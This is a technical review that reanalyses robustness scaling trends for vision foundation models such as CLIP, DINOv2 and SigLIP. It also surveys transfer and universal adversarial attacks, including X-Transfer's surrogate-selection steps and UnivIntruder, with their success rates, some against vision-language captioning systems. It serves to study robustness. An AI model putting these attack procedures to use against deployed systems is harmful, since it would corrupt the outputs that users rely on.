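ASR = 55.53 − 3.16 · log10(training images)

ASR = 141.18 − 13.39 · log10(parameters)

So ten times as much data goes with a success rate 3.16 points lower, and ten times as many parameters with one 13.39 points lower. But bigger models usually get more data, and a fit that leaves out model size credits some of its effect to data. The joint fit tries to separate them:

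ASR = 137.67 − 0.46 · log10(training images) − 12.53 · log10(parameters)

The size slope barely changes, but the data slope shrinks by about 85%. Under this fit, going from 400 million to 22 billion images would lower the success rate by only 0.8 points.

The lost part of the data slope can be traced exactly. Among these 36 models, a tenfold increase in data comes with about 1.64 times as many parameters, or 0.216 on the logarithmic scale. In an ordinary regression the single-variable slope is the joint slope plus whatever data picks up through size:

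−0.46 + (−12.53 × 0.216) ≈ −3.17,

which matches the fitted −3.16 up to rounding. Most of the apparent benefit of data in the first formula is therefore a benefit of size, provided that the joint fit has the size effect right.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.59 between dataset size and model size, based on the raw counts. The fit uses logarithms, which correlate at 0.65. This makes each slope's standard error about 1.3 times what it would be if size and data were unrelated, which is manageable. The models' wide scatter around the line is a bigger problem. Refitting the line to the paper's published averages gives a typical error of about 10 points. Model size and dataset size together explain 29% of the variation in success rates. To the nearest percent, model size alone explains the same amount, while dataset size alone explains 14%.

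With so much scatter, the data slope has a standard error of about 1.6 and a 95% interval of roughly −3.7 to +2.8. That interval includes the original −3.16, so the joint fit doesn't show that data has no effect. The size slope is also imprecise, with an interval of roughly −22 to −3, but it is clearly negative. Both intervals are probably too narrow because they are calculated as if the models were independent, and many come from the same few families.

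Removing one model, ViT-MAE, changes the data slope from negative to about +0.9, meaning that attacks succeed slightly more often against models trained on more data. Attacks on ViT-MAE succeed 65.8% of the time, about 32 points above the line. Its features work poorly with a plain added classification layer, and it labels only 52.3% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly.

### Principal components don't separate size from data

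The team tried to handle the correlation with principal component analysis, which replaces the two logarithms with two uncorrelated variables, each a weighted mixture of both logarithms. They fitted a linear function to these variables and converted the result back to data and size.

If both components stay in, this changes nothing, because the components are a rotation of the original variables. If β is the vector of ordinary regression slopes and V is the rotation, regressing on the components gives slopes γ = Vᵀβ, and converting back gives Vγ = VVᵀβ = β. An ordinary regression on the paper's tables gives −0.45, −12.53 and 137.67, which match the published coefficients except for a rounding difference in the first. The slopes on the components are easier to estimate separately, but converting them back restores the uncertainty.

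Principal components help with collinearity only when the analyst drops one, and doing so here would have made the analysis worse. Dataset sizes span more than four powers of ten and model sizes just over two, so the first component mostly follows dataset size. Keeping only that component would give slopes of about −3.2 for dataset size and −0.7 for model size, nearly the reverse of the published result, only because dataset sizes vary more.

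What does separate two correlated causes is models that differ in one and share the other, and the 36 include some of these.

### Size with the data held fixed

DINOv2 comes in four sizes, all based on the same 142 million images. The success rate falls from 32.6% for the 23-million-parameter version to 22.1%, 12.6% and then 10.3% for the largest. That averages about 13 points per tenfold increase in size, almost exactly the fitted trend, but the rate is 17 or 18 points for the first two steps and only 4 for the last, from 306 million parameters to 1.14 billion. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also saw white-box robustness level off past 300 million parameters, though their evidence was thin. Meta trained the three smaller versions largely to imitate the biggest one, so the four models aren't fully independent.

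Other families give mixed results. BEiT falls by 7.6 points from Base to Large, again close to the trend. The plain ViTs with 32-pixel patches fall by only about one point, from 40.8% to 39.7%, although the Large version has three and a half times as many parameters. Both versions use the same input resolution and pretraining data.

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found that larger DINOv2 models were more robust than smaller ones, but larger CLIP models were less robust. It measured how far a model's output vector moves when someone compresses, blurs or brightens a picture. In Zimmerli and colleagues' tables, by contrast, CLIP models trained on one filtered dataset of two billion images improve from 30.4% to 24.0% between the Base and Large sizes. The difference in measures may explain the conflict,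 because an output vector can move a long way without changing the label.

### What counts as a parameter

The paper's parameter counts make model sizes hard to compare, because for CLIP and SigLIP they include the text encoder, which turns class names into vectors and never processes the image. The paper lists a supervised ViT-B/16 at 88 million parameters and a CLIP ViT-B/16 at 150 million, though their image encoders are about the same size. SigLIP 2's Base model has 375 million parameters and the first SigLIP's has 203 million, mostly because SigLIP 2 has a larger text vocabulary. Their success rates are nearly identical, at 29.8% and 30.5%.

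CLIP ViT-H's image encoder has 632 million parameters, and SigLIP 2 SO400's has about 400 million. Most of PaliGemma's parameters are in its language model. The joint fit predicts a success rate of 14.3% for PaliGemma, but the paper measured 32.0%. Some evidence suggests that the language model's parameters shouldn't be counted. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that enlarging the language model while keeping the same image encoder did not improve accuracy under gradient-based attack, perhaps because the attack corrupts the encoder's output before it reaches the language model.

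DINOv2-G is the only one of the 36 models whose image encoder has a billion parameters, so any conclusions from the fitted line about encoders of that size depend largely on one model.

### DINOv2-G, ten points below the line

For DINOv2-G, with 1.14 billion parameters and 142 million images, the joint fit gives

137.67 − 0.46 × 8.15 − 12.53 × 9.06 ≈ 20.4%.

The measured success rate is 10.3%, about half that. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's lead to careful selection of its training images, and conclude that quality can matter more than volume. That may be right, but the fit's typical error is about ten points, so this gap alone doesn't need a special explanation. A better reason to look for one is that attacks succeed against DINOv2-L only 12.6% of the time, compared with 31.8% for a supervised ViT-L/16 and 23% to 27% for the plain CLIP ViT-L/14s. All of these are Vision Transformers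 with image encoders of about 300 million parameters, so neither size nor broad architecture explains the difference.

Much of DINOv2-G's lead comes from masks, which make up two of the six categories. It beats CLIP ViT-H by more than 30 points on each mask category but loses by 11 on artistic styles. Across the other four categories, the average success rates are 10.0% for DINOv2-G, 12.5% for CLIP ViT-H and 9.2% for SigLIP 2 SO400. With only one mask category, or none, the results would have supported a rather different conclusion about curated data.

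DINOv2's training objective could explain its resistance to masks. The model learns to predict the features of hidden patches from the rest of the picture, which is decent preparation for pictures with shapes laid over them. Its training also varies colours at random, and DINOv2-G has the lowest attack success rate of all 36 models on colour changes. But hiding patches can't be sufficient, because ViT-MAE also trained on hidden patches and did worst of all on circle masks, with a 90.4% attack success rate. SwinV2-L, a supervised model with a sixth of DINOv2-G's parameters, did best on them.

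Meta picked many of DINOv2's images from the web because they resembled pictures in existing datasets, including ImageNet. The test pictures come from ImageNet, so "curated" here partly means more similar to the test. DINOv2 also has a classification layer trained on ImageNet labels, whereas the CLIP models classified zero-shot. How a backbone gets its classification layer can matter a good deal. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that self-supervised backbones' advantage over supervised ones under adversarial attack narrows considerably after fine-tuning.

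This kind of resistance can be specific to what a network was trained on. The team fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50, a 26-million-parameter network trained on 1.2 million pictures, for three epochs with a polygon mask over half of its training pictures. On ten easy ImageNet classes under the heaviest mask, it labelled 87.2% of pictures correctly, about the same as the much better pretrained DINOv2-B at 86.5%. The original ResNet-50 scored 26.2%, and six human volunteers averaged 93.3%. The fine-tuned network coped with new mask shapes and rotations but did worse when the mask's colours changed.

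### Same size, different data

An appendix compares four CLIP ViT-L/14 models that differ mainly in training data, so it tests the effect of data more cleanly than any trend across the whole collection. MetaCLIP selects web images by matching their captions to a list of concepts, and "full" refers to its larger version. DFN-2B contains images that a separate filtering network rated highly. EVA02-L was trained on a mix of two web collections, LAION-2B and COYO-700M. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

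| Model | Training images | Hue | Heaviest circle mask | Densest polygon mask | Worst corruptions | Styles | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP 400M | 400 million | 16.1 | 83.0 | 69.0 | 51.6 | 9.5 | 27.1 |
| MetaCLIP full | 2.5 billion | 14.5 | 77.3 | 72.7 | 45.5 | 8.3 | 24.3 |
| DFN-2B | 2 billion | 10.8 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 41.6 | 9.0 | 24.0 |
| EVA02-L | 2 billion | 11.5 | 69.8 | 62.2 | 29.6 | 6.3 | 18.5 |

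The two MetaCLIP models come closest to differing only in data volume. Going from 400 million images to 2.5 billion lowers the average by 2.8 points, or about 3.5 points per tenfold increase. The paper lists a slightly different activation function for the smaller-data version, so the two may differ in more than volume. Two smaller CLIP ViT-B/32 models, trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B, show a drop of about 2.5 points per tenfold increase. Both figures are much closer to the single-variable slope of 3.16 than to the joint fit's 0.46. More data seems to help a little with these image changes when the model stays the same, and the joint fit probably understates the effect.

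Zimmerli and colleagues instead describe the gain from MetaCLIP's extra volume as minimal and credit EVA02-L's lead to combining several good sources. But EVA02-L's developers also altered the standard ViT-L/14 design and started from weights already trained to reproduce another CLIP model's features, and either change could explain its lead. EVA02-B, which used the same mixture as EVA02-L, averages 29.7%, compared with 30.4% for the DFN-2B model of the same size. If the mixture were responsible for a lead of more than five points at the Large size, one would expect a lead of more than 0.7 points at Base.

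Among the five plain ViT-L/14s in the full results, the two trained on 400 million images score 26.5% and 27.1%, and the three trained on 1.4 to 2.5 billion score between 23.1% and 24.3%. The best of these three was trained on DataComp-1B, the smallest of their datasets. The way its images were selected may explain this, but the three scores differ by only about a percentage point.

The best pretraining data depends on the test. DFN-2B is better than both MetaCLIP models on hue and on the worst corruptions, but worse on heavy masks. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that its filter removes pictures with partly hidden objects. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compared six pretraining sources for CLIP on natural distribution shifts and also found that no source was best on all of them. Shutterstock photographs gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit pictures gave the best robustness on household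 objects in odd positions.

The paper also fits separate trends for web-crawled and other datasets, and puts the web-crawled models several points higher at the same volume. This is weak evidence for curation. The published coefficients can be reproduced only if the WebLI images behind SigLIP and the DINOv2 images are counted as not web-crawled, although both came from the web. The comparison is in effect between CLIP models and PaliGemma on one side and all the other models on the other.

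The paper almost certainly also mislabels Swin-L, which it lists as trained on ImageNet-1K alone. It takes the model's average of 22.0% as a sign that architecture and training can make up for a small dataset. But Swin's developers released the Large size only with ImageNet-21K pretraining, and the model's clean accuracy of 86.6% is about three points above what ARES-Bench measured for Swin-B without that pretraining. Correcting the label would move the joint data slope only to about −0.7.

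### Gradient-based tests

Zimmerli and colleagues end by calling for tests of whether their trends hold under gradient-based attacks. Nobody appears to have refitted the trends with such attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) had already fitted scaling laws for model size, data volume and data quality under gradient-based attack, but for adversarially trained classifiers of 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images.

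*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest test on one of the 36 models, and the result is discouraging. It used DINOv2-S to classify pictures from PASCAL VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs. Flipping a picture, compressing it as a JPEG or removing its colour each lowered accuracy by less than one point, while white-box PGD at 3/255 lowered it from 94.9% to zero. This shows that resistance to ordinary edits can't stand in for a wide margin, though a white-box result doesn't establish how the model would perform against transferred images.

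The missing transfer-attack experiment would take fairly little compute. Zimmerli and colleagues logged 322.5 GPU hours for the whole project, and most of the compute in a transfer attack goes into making the images, which a tester could make once on a few surrogates and reuse for all 36 targets. Input resolution would need more care than it got here. Each model received images through its own standard preprocessing, at widths that include 224 and 384 pixels. These differences matter little for a mask that covers the whole image, but much more for a transferred perturbation.

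## CLIP and DINOv2 encoders under transferred perturbations

The most direct test would be to make adversarial images on ordinary ImageNet-1K classifiers and submit them to web-pretrained encoders with more than a billion parameters. Two studies come close, but both report results for individual billion-parameter encoders only in charts. One attacked DINOv2-G, which has 1.14 billion parameters, with images made on ImageNet-pretrained backbones. The other attacked CLIP encoders with up to about 4.4 billion parameters, and its baselines include perturbations computed on ImageNet classifiers. The largest single encoder with numerical classification results has about 170 million parameters. No test of this kind has been found for DINOv3 or SigLIP 2.

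### From a classification loss to a zero-shot label

An attack on ResNet-50 raises the loss of a classifier with 1,000 fixed outputs. CLIP has no such outputs. It converts the picture into a list of numbers, the image embedding z, and converts a phrase such as "a photo of a goldfish" for each class k into a text embedding t_k. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, the score for class k is

s_k = z · t_k / τ,

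where τ is a small constant fixed in training. The predicted label is the class with the highest score.

The perturbation leaves the text embeddings alone and moves only z. If it moves z by Δz, class j overtakes the correct class y when

Δz · (t_j − t_y) > z · (t_y − t_j).

The right-hand side is the correct class's lead in similarity. If an image of a goldfish has a similarity of 0.30 to "goldfish" and 0.27 to "lobster", the lead is 0.03, and any perturbation that reduces the lead by more than 0.03 changes the label.

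The text embeddings therefore do the job of the weights in an ordinary final layer. If p_k is the probability that the scores give to class k, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the picture is

g_t = Jᵀ (Σ_k p_k t_k − t_y) / τ,

where J records how each number in z responds to each pixel value. The first-order account applies to this g_t as it does to any other. A ResNet-50 that has never processed a caption can still be a useful surrogate, provided its gradient has some positive alignment with g_t.

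An attacker can also ignore the labels and push the image embedding away from its original position. CLIP is trained to place an image's embedding near that of matching text, so a large move will usually weaken the match. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) tested this as a white-box attack on three Vision Transformers with ε = 2/255. The attack fooled the models on 96.5% to 98.1% of images, while PGD with access to the labels fooled them on at least 99.8%.

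### Why clean accuracy matters here

Zero-shot CLIP classifies fewer clean ImageNet images correctly than a model trained on ImageNet labels, so its accuracy under attack starts from a lower baseline. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models with ImageNet classifiers of the same architecture and concluded that CLIP is considerably less robust to adversarial attacks. The paper's transfer results look quite different after accounting for clean accuracy.

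The next table covers two of their attacks at ε = 8/255. The momentum attack computes perturbations on a surrogate model and transfers them to the target. NES estimates the target's gradient without a surrogate, by querying the target with many nearby images. "Share lost" is the drop in accuracy divided by clean accuracy. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Share lost to transfer | Share lost to queries |
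|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 47.9 | 37 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.9 | 52.3 | 13 | 49 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 76.2 | 44.5 | 42 | 25 |
| ResNet-101, CLIP | 62.3 | 54.8 | 12 | 42 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 78.7 | 76.5 | 3 | 9 |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 63.4 | 61.1 | 4 | 35 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 84.2 | 79.3 | 6 | 10 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 66.9 | 62.6 | 6 | 36 |

Under the transfer attack, the CLIP ViT-B/16 is 17 points less accurate than its ImageNet counterpart, but it was already 17 points less accurate on clean pictures. The two models lose about the same share. The CLIP ResNets lose only about a third as much as the ImageNet ResNets. (The clean accuracies come from the full validation set and the attacks from 1,000 randomly chosen images, so differences of a point or two mean nothing.)

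The query attack gives the opposite result. Every CLIP model loses a larger share than its counterpart, and the CLIP transformers lose about four times as much. Misalignment with a surrogate can't protect against NES, so these larger losses are good evidence that the CLIP models have narrower margins than the ImageNet models, and that low alignment protects them from transferred images.

The benchmark's smallest successful perturbations support this. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, the median budget at which I-FGSM succeeds is 0.002 in a white-box attack and 0.040 in a transfer attack. On the linear account, the alignment is the white-box budget divided by the transfer budget, or about 0.05. For the CLIP ResNet-50, the budgets are 0.001 and 0.060, so the alignment is about 0.02. The white-box figures have only one significant digit, but rounding can't explain the whole difference between the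 two alignments.

Among the CLIP models, which share their training data, the ResNets lose 12% to 15% of their accuracy to transfer attacks, and the two transformers lose about 4% to 6%. Size seems to matter less than architecture. The largest CLIP ResNet in the benchmark, RN50x16, has an image encoder of about 170 million parameters, over four times as many as the CLIP ResNet-50, but both lose 13%. The wording of the class descriptions also matters little. When Wang and colleagues replaced CLIP's handwritten prompts with learned ones, the ViT-B/16 lost 7% instead of 6%.

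The benchmark's standard transformers were almost certainly pretrained on ImageNet-21K, because an ImageNet accuracy of 84.2% is far above the 75.8% that ARES-Bench measured for a ViT-B trained on ImageNet-1K alone. The comparison is therefore not purely between 400 million web image-text pairs and ImageNet-1K.

Another way to control for clean accuracy is to compare models that have the same accuracy. The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), did this for natural shifts, pairing its best zero-shot ViT-L/14 with a ResNet-101. However, the ViT-L/14 image encoder has about 300 million parameters, several times as many as the ResNet-101. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) instead attacked a CLIP ViT-L/14 on 1,000 images that it and every surrogate label correctly. Its attack queries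 the target and uses ImageNet surrogates to guide the search. The surrogates made the search more effective, so their gradients contain some information about CLIP's, but this doesn't measure how well adversarial images would transfer without queries.

### Making CLIP choose a particular wrong label

So far, any wrong label has counted as a success. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong label, which is much harder with 1,000 classes. We can also learn more from it about what two models share. Perturbations can cause errors in many ways, but if two models both label a perturbed goldfish as a school bus, they probably use some of the same patterns to recognise school buses.

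In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) made targeted adversarial images on ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1K and tested them on models including CLIP's ViT-B/32, whose image encoder has about 88 million parameters. They used ε = 16/255 and 300 steps of an attack that combined momentum, random resizing and smoothed gradients. The table gives success rates in percent for images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on two that had mild adversarial training. The lengths in the table are Euclidean and refer to the perturbations used in that training.

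| Surrogate | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 77.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Adversarially trained, length 0.1 | 84.0 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| Adversarially trained, length 1 | 67.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

The ordinary surrogate's 0.4% success rate against CLIP mostly reflects the surrogate rather than CLIP's robustness, since another ResNet-50 with the same architecture and training images fools CLIP more than a quarter of the time. Springer and colleagues argue that an ordinary network relies partly on features that few other networks share, while a slightly robust one relies on features that overlap with those of every network they tested. Very robust surrogates did worse than slightly robust ones, probably because they ignore many of the fragile features that ordinary targets use.

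CLIP is still harder to steer under all three surrogates than the ordinary ViT-B/32, which has the same architecture. The gap narrows from a factor of about ten with the ordinary surrogate to 1.3 with the most robust one. If CLIP resisted mainly because of a wide margin, changing the surrogate shouldn't have narrowed the gap so much.

### DINOv2 and ImageNet-pretrained surrogates

In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), largely the team behind *Dithering Defense*, tested transfer between 18 self-supervised Vision Transformers with 21 million to 1.14 billion parameters. Four were DINOv2 models, and according to the paper, the other 14 were pretrained only on ImageNet. The largest DINOv2 model and one of the 14, an I-JEPA model, each have about a billion parameters but were pretrained on different amounts of data.

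For classification, each backbone was given a linear layer trained on ImageNet and tested on Imagenette, a subset of ten easy ImageNet classes. The task-specific attack raises the loss of this final classification layer. The task-agnostic attack doesn't need the layer. It subtracts the average feature vector from the features of both the clean and the attacked picture, then uses PGD to minimise the cosine similarity between the two. Without the subtraction, features that are large for every picture would keep the similarity high whatever the attack did.

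The main experiments limited the perturbation's maximum size and also kept its root-mean-square size to about 2.6 grey levels. White-box attacks were very effective, with the task-agnostic attack reducing DINOv2-B's accuracy from 90.5% to 0.2%. Attacks rarely transferred between backbones, and the results were inconsistent, though transfer was somewhat more likely between models of different sizes pretrained with the same method. The targets included DINOv2-G, but the discussion gives no figure for it, and the team describes no effect of size or data on transfer resistance.

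A follow-up test shows how much this depended on the attack. The team raised the root-mean-square change to about 6.4 grey levels and made adversarial images on iBOT-B, an ImageNet-pretrained model with 85 million parameters. They added momentum and then SIA, an attack that randomly alters each block of the image in a different way. The next table gives the percentage of clean accuracy lost by three targets of the same size.

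| Attack on iBOT-B | MSN-B (ImageNet) | MAE-B (ImageNet) | DINOv2-B (142 million images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, task-specific | 26 | 38 | 8 |
| Momentum, task-specific | 50 | 54 | 23 |
| SIA, task-specific | 76 | 75 | 53 |
| SIA, task-agnostic | 79 | 81 | 57 |

DINOv2-B loses less accuracy than the other two under every attack, but still loses more than half under the strongest one. Plain PGD, the only method used in the 18-model experiment, lowers its accuracy by just 8% even at the larger perturbation budget. The low transfer rates in that experiment are therefore weak evidence that DINOv2-G would resist a modern attack.

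DINOv2-B's advantage may come from its larger training set, but it may also come from its patch size, since DINOv2-B uses 14-pixel patches while the surrogate and the other two targets use 16-pixel patches. Bhojanapalli and colleagues observed that perturbations for transformers line up with patch borders, so a different patch size could reduce alignment by itself. DINOv2's training method combines those of DINO and iBOT, so iBOT-B should be a better surrogate for it than most models.

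Larger size gave DINOv2 some protection in a white-box test of image retrieval, where the model has to find other photographs of the same building. On the easy version of the task, the attack cut DINOv2-L's average precision from 87.9% to 1.0%, and the larger DINOv2-G's from 85.2% to 7.4%. Pulfer and colleagues note this advantage, but also that the attack severely reduced the performance of all four sizes.

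DINOv2 also resisted transfer in *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), which attacked detectors that use frozen backbones to tell synthetic images from real ones. Attacks transferred between Swin and CLIP about 56% of the time, but attacks made on other backbones fooled DINOv2 only 8% to 10% of the time. The paper attributes this resistance to details of DINOv2's architecture, including "register" tokens, which give the network extra places to store information about the whole image. Synthetic image detectors rely on different cues from object classifiers, so these rates may not apply to object classifiers.

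A closer surrogate can probably overcome some of this resistance. *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (2023) used two CLIP models as surrogates at 16/255 to make images from known classes look as if they came from outside those classes. The perturbed images seriously disrupted the detection of unfamiliar images by DINOv2 and by SWAG, a family of models pretrained on web images with hashtags. Web pretraining therefore doesn't prevent perturbations from transferring between CLIP and DINOv2, even though the two learn from different data with different objectives.

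### X-Transfer: one perturbation for every picture

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, tested the largest CLIP encoders in this literature. Their attack computes a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker can add to any picture without further computation. An attacker who perturbs each picture separately could also use this pattern, so its success rate is a lower limit on what the best attack with the same perturbation budget could achieve.

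The pattern δ has a budget of 12/255. The attack minimises the cosine similarity between a picture's embeddings with and without the pattern, averaged over many pictures and several surrogate CLIP encoders. It uses no text. Since it only compares embeddings from the same encoder, it can combine encoders with embeddings of different lengths.

The surrogates come from a pool of 16, 32 or 64 encoders, and each step uses only a quarter of the pool:

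1. Draw a batch of pictures from ImageNet.
2. Give each encoder i in the pool the score R_i + √(2 ln n / n_i). Here R_i is a running average of the similarity between the encoder's clean and perturbed embeddings, n_i is the number of times the attack has used that encoder, and n is the total for all encoders.
3. Select the encoders with the highest scores: 4 of 16, 8 of 32 or 16 of 64.
4. Average their losses, move δ by 0.5/255 against the sign of the gradient, and clip it to the budget.
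5. Update R_i and n_i for the selected encoders.

A high R_i means that the pattern still hardly moves that encoder's embeddings, so the first term raises the scores of encoders that are still hard to fool. The second term raises the scores of encoders that the attack has rarely used. After 1,000 selections, an encoder used 100 times with R_i = 0.8 scores about 1.17. One used 10 times with R_i = 0.5 scores about 1.68, so the attack selects it first.

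Most of the attack's strength comes from its varied pool of encoders rather than from this selection rule. With the pool of 16, the success rate averaged over eight datasets is 69.2% with the rule and 66.9% when the attack picks encoders at random.

### The held-out encoders

The team tested the pattern on nine CLIP encoders that were not in any pool. The parameter counts in the next table are approximate and cover only the image encoder.

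| Target | Parameters | Pretraining data | Closest relative in the pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | 38 and 56 million | 400 million pairs | None with the same data |
| OpenAI ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 | 88, 86 and 304 million | 400 million pairs | None with the same data |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 93 million | WebLI, about 10 billion images | SigLIP SO400M, same data |
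| CLIPA ViT-H/14 | 632 million | DataComp-1B, 1.4 billion pairs | CLIPA ViT-bigG/14, same data |
| MetaCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 1.8 billion | 2.5 billion pairs | MetaCLIP ViT-H/14, same data |
| EVA02-E/14 | 4.4 billion | LAION-2B, 2 billion pairs | EVA02-E/14+, same data |

On zero-shot ImageNet, the pattern from the pool of 64 removed 63.4% of the targets' clean accuracy on average.

The largest targets are only loosely "held-out", as the last column shows. The pool of 16 is a cleaner test because its largest transformer is ViT-L/14, with about 300 million parameters, and its ConvNeXts are smaller still. The average success rate on ImageNet was still 56.0%, so most of the success doesn't depend on surrogates as large as the biggest targets.

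The paper gives only average figures for the nine encoders, which could hide large differences between them. If the two encoders at the billion-parameter scale had lost no accuracy, an average loss of 81.5% across the other seven would still produce the reported 63.4%. Huang and colleagues report that their pattern beat every baseline on each of the nine targets, so it had some effect on the largest encoders, but they don't report how much accuracy those encoders lost.

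Huang and colleagues suggest that large encoders with extensive training data are harder to fool, but their evidence is indirect. Their selection rule favours encoders that the pattern has not yet fooled, and the ten surrogates it selected most often from the pool of 64 included ViT-H/14 encoders trained on billions of pairs. The attack had access to these surrogates' gradients, however, so this is closer to white-box evidence than to evidence about transfer.

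### What ImageNet surrogates achieved on the same targets

The baselines in the X-Transfer study come closest to the direct test. GD-UAP, TRM-UAP and Meta-UAP are earlier universal attacks that use ordinary ImageNet classifiers as surrogates. ETU and C-PGC each use one CLIP encoder as the surrogate. The next table gives the average share of accuracy lost by the nine CLIP targets, in percent.

| Attack | Surrogates | Zero-shot ImageNet | Average over eight datasets |
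|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP | ImageNet ResNet-152 | 24.3 | 40.7 |
| TRM-UAP | ImageNet GoogLeNet | 27.0 | 42.0 |
| Meta-UAP | ImageNet DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 | 30.9 | 50.8 |
| C-PGC | CLIP ResNet-101 | 19.3 | 24.2 |
| ETU | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 34.1 | 49.8 |
| C-PGC | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 40.4 | 51.6 |
| X-Transfer's objective | One CLIP encoder | 31.2 | 48.4 |
| X-Transfer | Pool of 16 CLIP encoders | 56.0 | 69.2 |
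| X-Transfer | Pool of 64 CLIP encoders | 63.4 | 75.6 |

Three small convolutional networks trained on 1.3 million pictures produced a single pattern that removed 30.9% of the accuracy of web-pretrained encoders. That is almost the same as the 31.2% from one CLIP encoder with X-Transfer's own objective. A CLIP ResNet-101 was a worse surrogate than any of the ImageNet classifiers, though it shared its data and training method with five of the targets. (OpenAI's ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16 are themselves among the nine targets, which may flatter the attacks that used them as surrogates.)

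CLIP surrogates had no clear advantage over ImageNet ones, which argues against the idea that web pretraining makes CLIP encoders fundamentally different from ImageNet classifiers. Architecture looks more important in this comparison, because perturbations made on CLIP ResNets transferred poorly to CLIP transformers, while those made on transformers transferred reasonably well to ResNets.

The 30.9% probably isn't just the damage that any perturbation of this size would cause. The study has no random-noise control, but AdvCLIP, another of its baselines, is a rough substitute, and its patterns removed less than 3% of accuracy on ImageNet. Most baseline patterns came from their developers' public code, so the perturbation budgets may differ somewhat between methods.

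Transfer looks stronger in the averages over eight datasets than on ImageNet alone. Two of the datasets are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose tiny images have to be enlarged for CLIP and contain little fine detail to offset the effect of an added pattern. With X-Transfer's pattern added, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 labelled 87.6% of CIFAR-10 images "ship" and 99.2% of CIFAR-100 images "ray". On ImageNet, its most common prediction was "jay", for 18.0% of images.

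### Encoders of about a billion parameters in captioning systems

The study does give numbers for one encoder of about a billion parameters, although the task is captioning. Four of its targets attach a CLIP-type image encoder to a language model that describes the picture. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which has about 300 million parameters, while MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 use a giant EVA-CLIP transformer with about a billion. The table gives the percentage by which each pattern lowered CIDEr on COCO photographs. CIDEr measures how well a caption matches human ones.

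| System | Encoder | GD-UAP | TRM-UAP | Meta-UAP | X-Transfer, 16 surrogates | X-Transfer, 64 surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | ViT-L/14 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 19.2 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| LLaVA-7B | ViT-L/14 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 11.1 | 21.0 | 29.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP giant | 7.2 | 7.2 | 11.1 | 23.2 | 28.6 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP giant | 12.3 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 44.8 | 64.1 |

The patterns from ImageNet surrogates lowered the scores of the systems with the giant encoder by 4.5% to 12.3%, and of those with the smaller encoder by 3.5% to 19.2%. X-Transfer lowered BLIP-2's score the most of the four. These results don't suggest that a billion parameters protect an encoder, even against patterns from the pool of 16, which contains no encoder nearly as large. The two systems with the giant encoder also had an advantage because they take images 364 and 448 pixels wide, so the team had to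 stretch a 224-pixel pattern to fit.

The evidence is limited because components other than the encoder strongly affect the results. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA share an image encoder but differ by more than 20 points under the strongest attack, and so do MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2. Differences that large could easily hide an effect of encoder size. Captions also fail differently from labels, since a caption with one wrong object keeps part of its score.

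### From CLIP to ImageNet classifiers

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used CLIP as the surrogate rather than the target. Their attack, UnivIntruder, uses one public CLIP model to compute a universal perturbation that makes other classifiers predict a chosen class. The attacker knows the names of the target's classes and has an unrelated public image dataset, but has neither the target's training data nor any model trained on it.

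Those pictures create a difficulty. If the public set contains mostly animals, a perturbation tuned to them may depend on animal features that are absent elsewhere. UnivIntruder therefore works with changes in CLIP's embeddings instead of the embeddings themselves. For each picture it computes

image change = E_I(x + δ) − E_I(x),

text change = E_T(chosen class) − E_T(original class),

where E_I and E_T are CLIP's image and text encoders. It then trains δ to make the image change more similar to the text change for the chosen class than to the text changes for all the other classes. Random changes of scale, rotation and position during training keep δ from depending too closely on this particular surrogate.

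The attack's best success rate on normally trained ImageNet classifiers was 85.1%, in tests that covered 85 models and four datasets. To succeed, it had to produce a chosen label on images it had never processed. By the reasoning that Springer and colleagues apply to targeted attacks, CLIP and those classifiers must rely on some of the same patterns to recognise the chosen class, even though CLIP learned it from web captions and the classifiers learned it from ImageNet labels.

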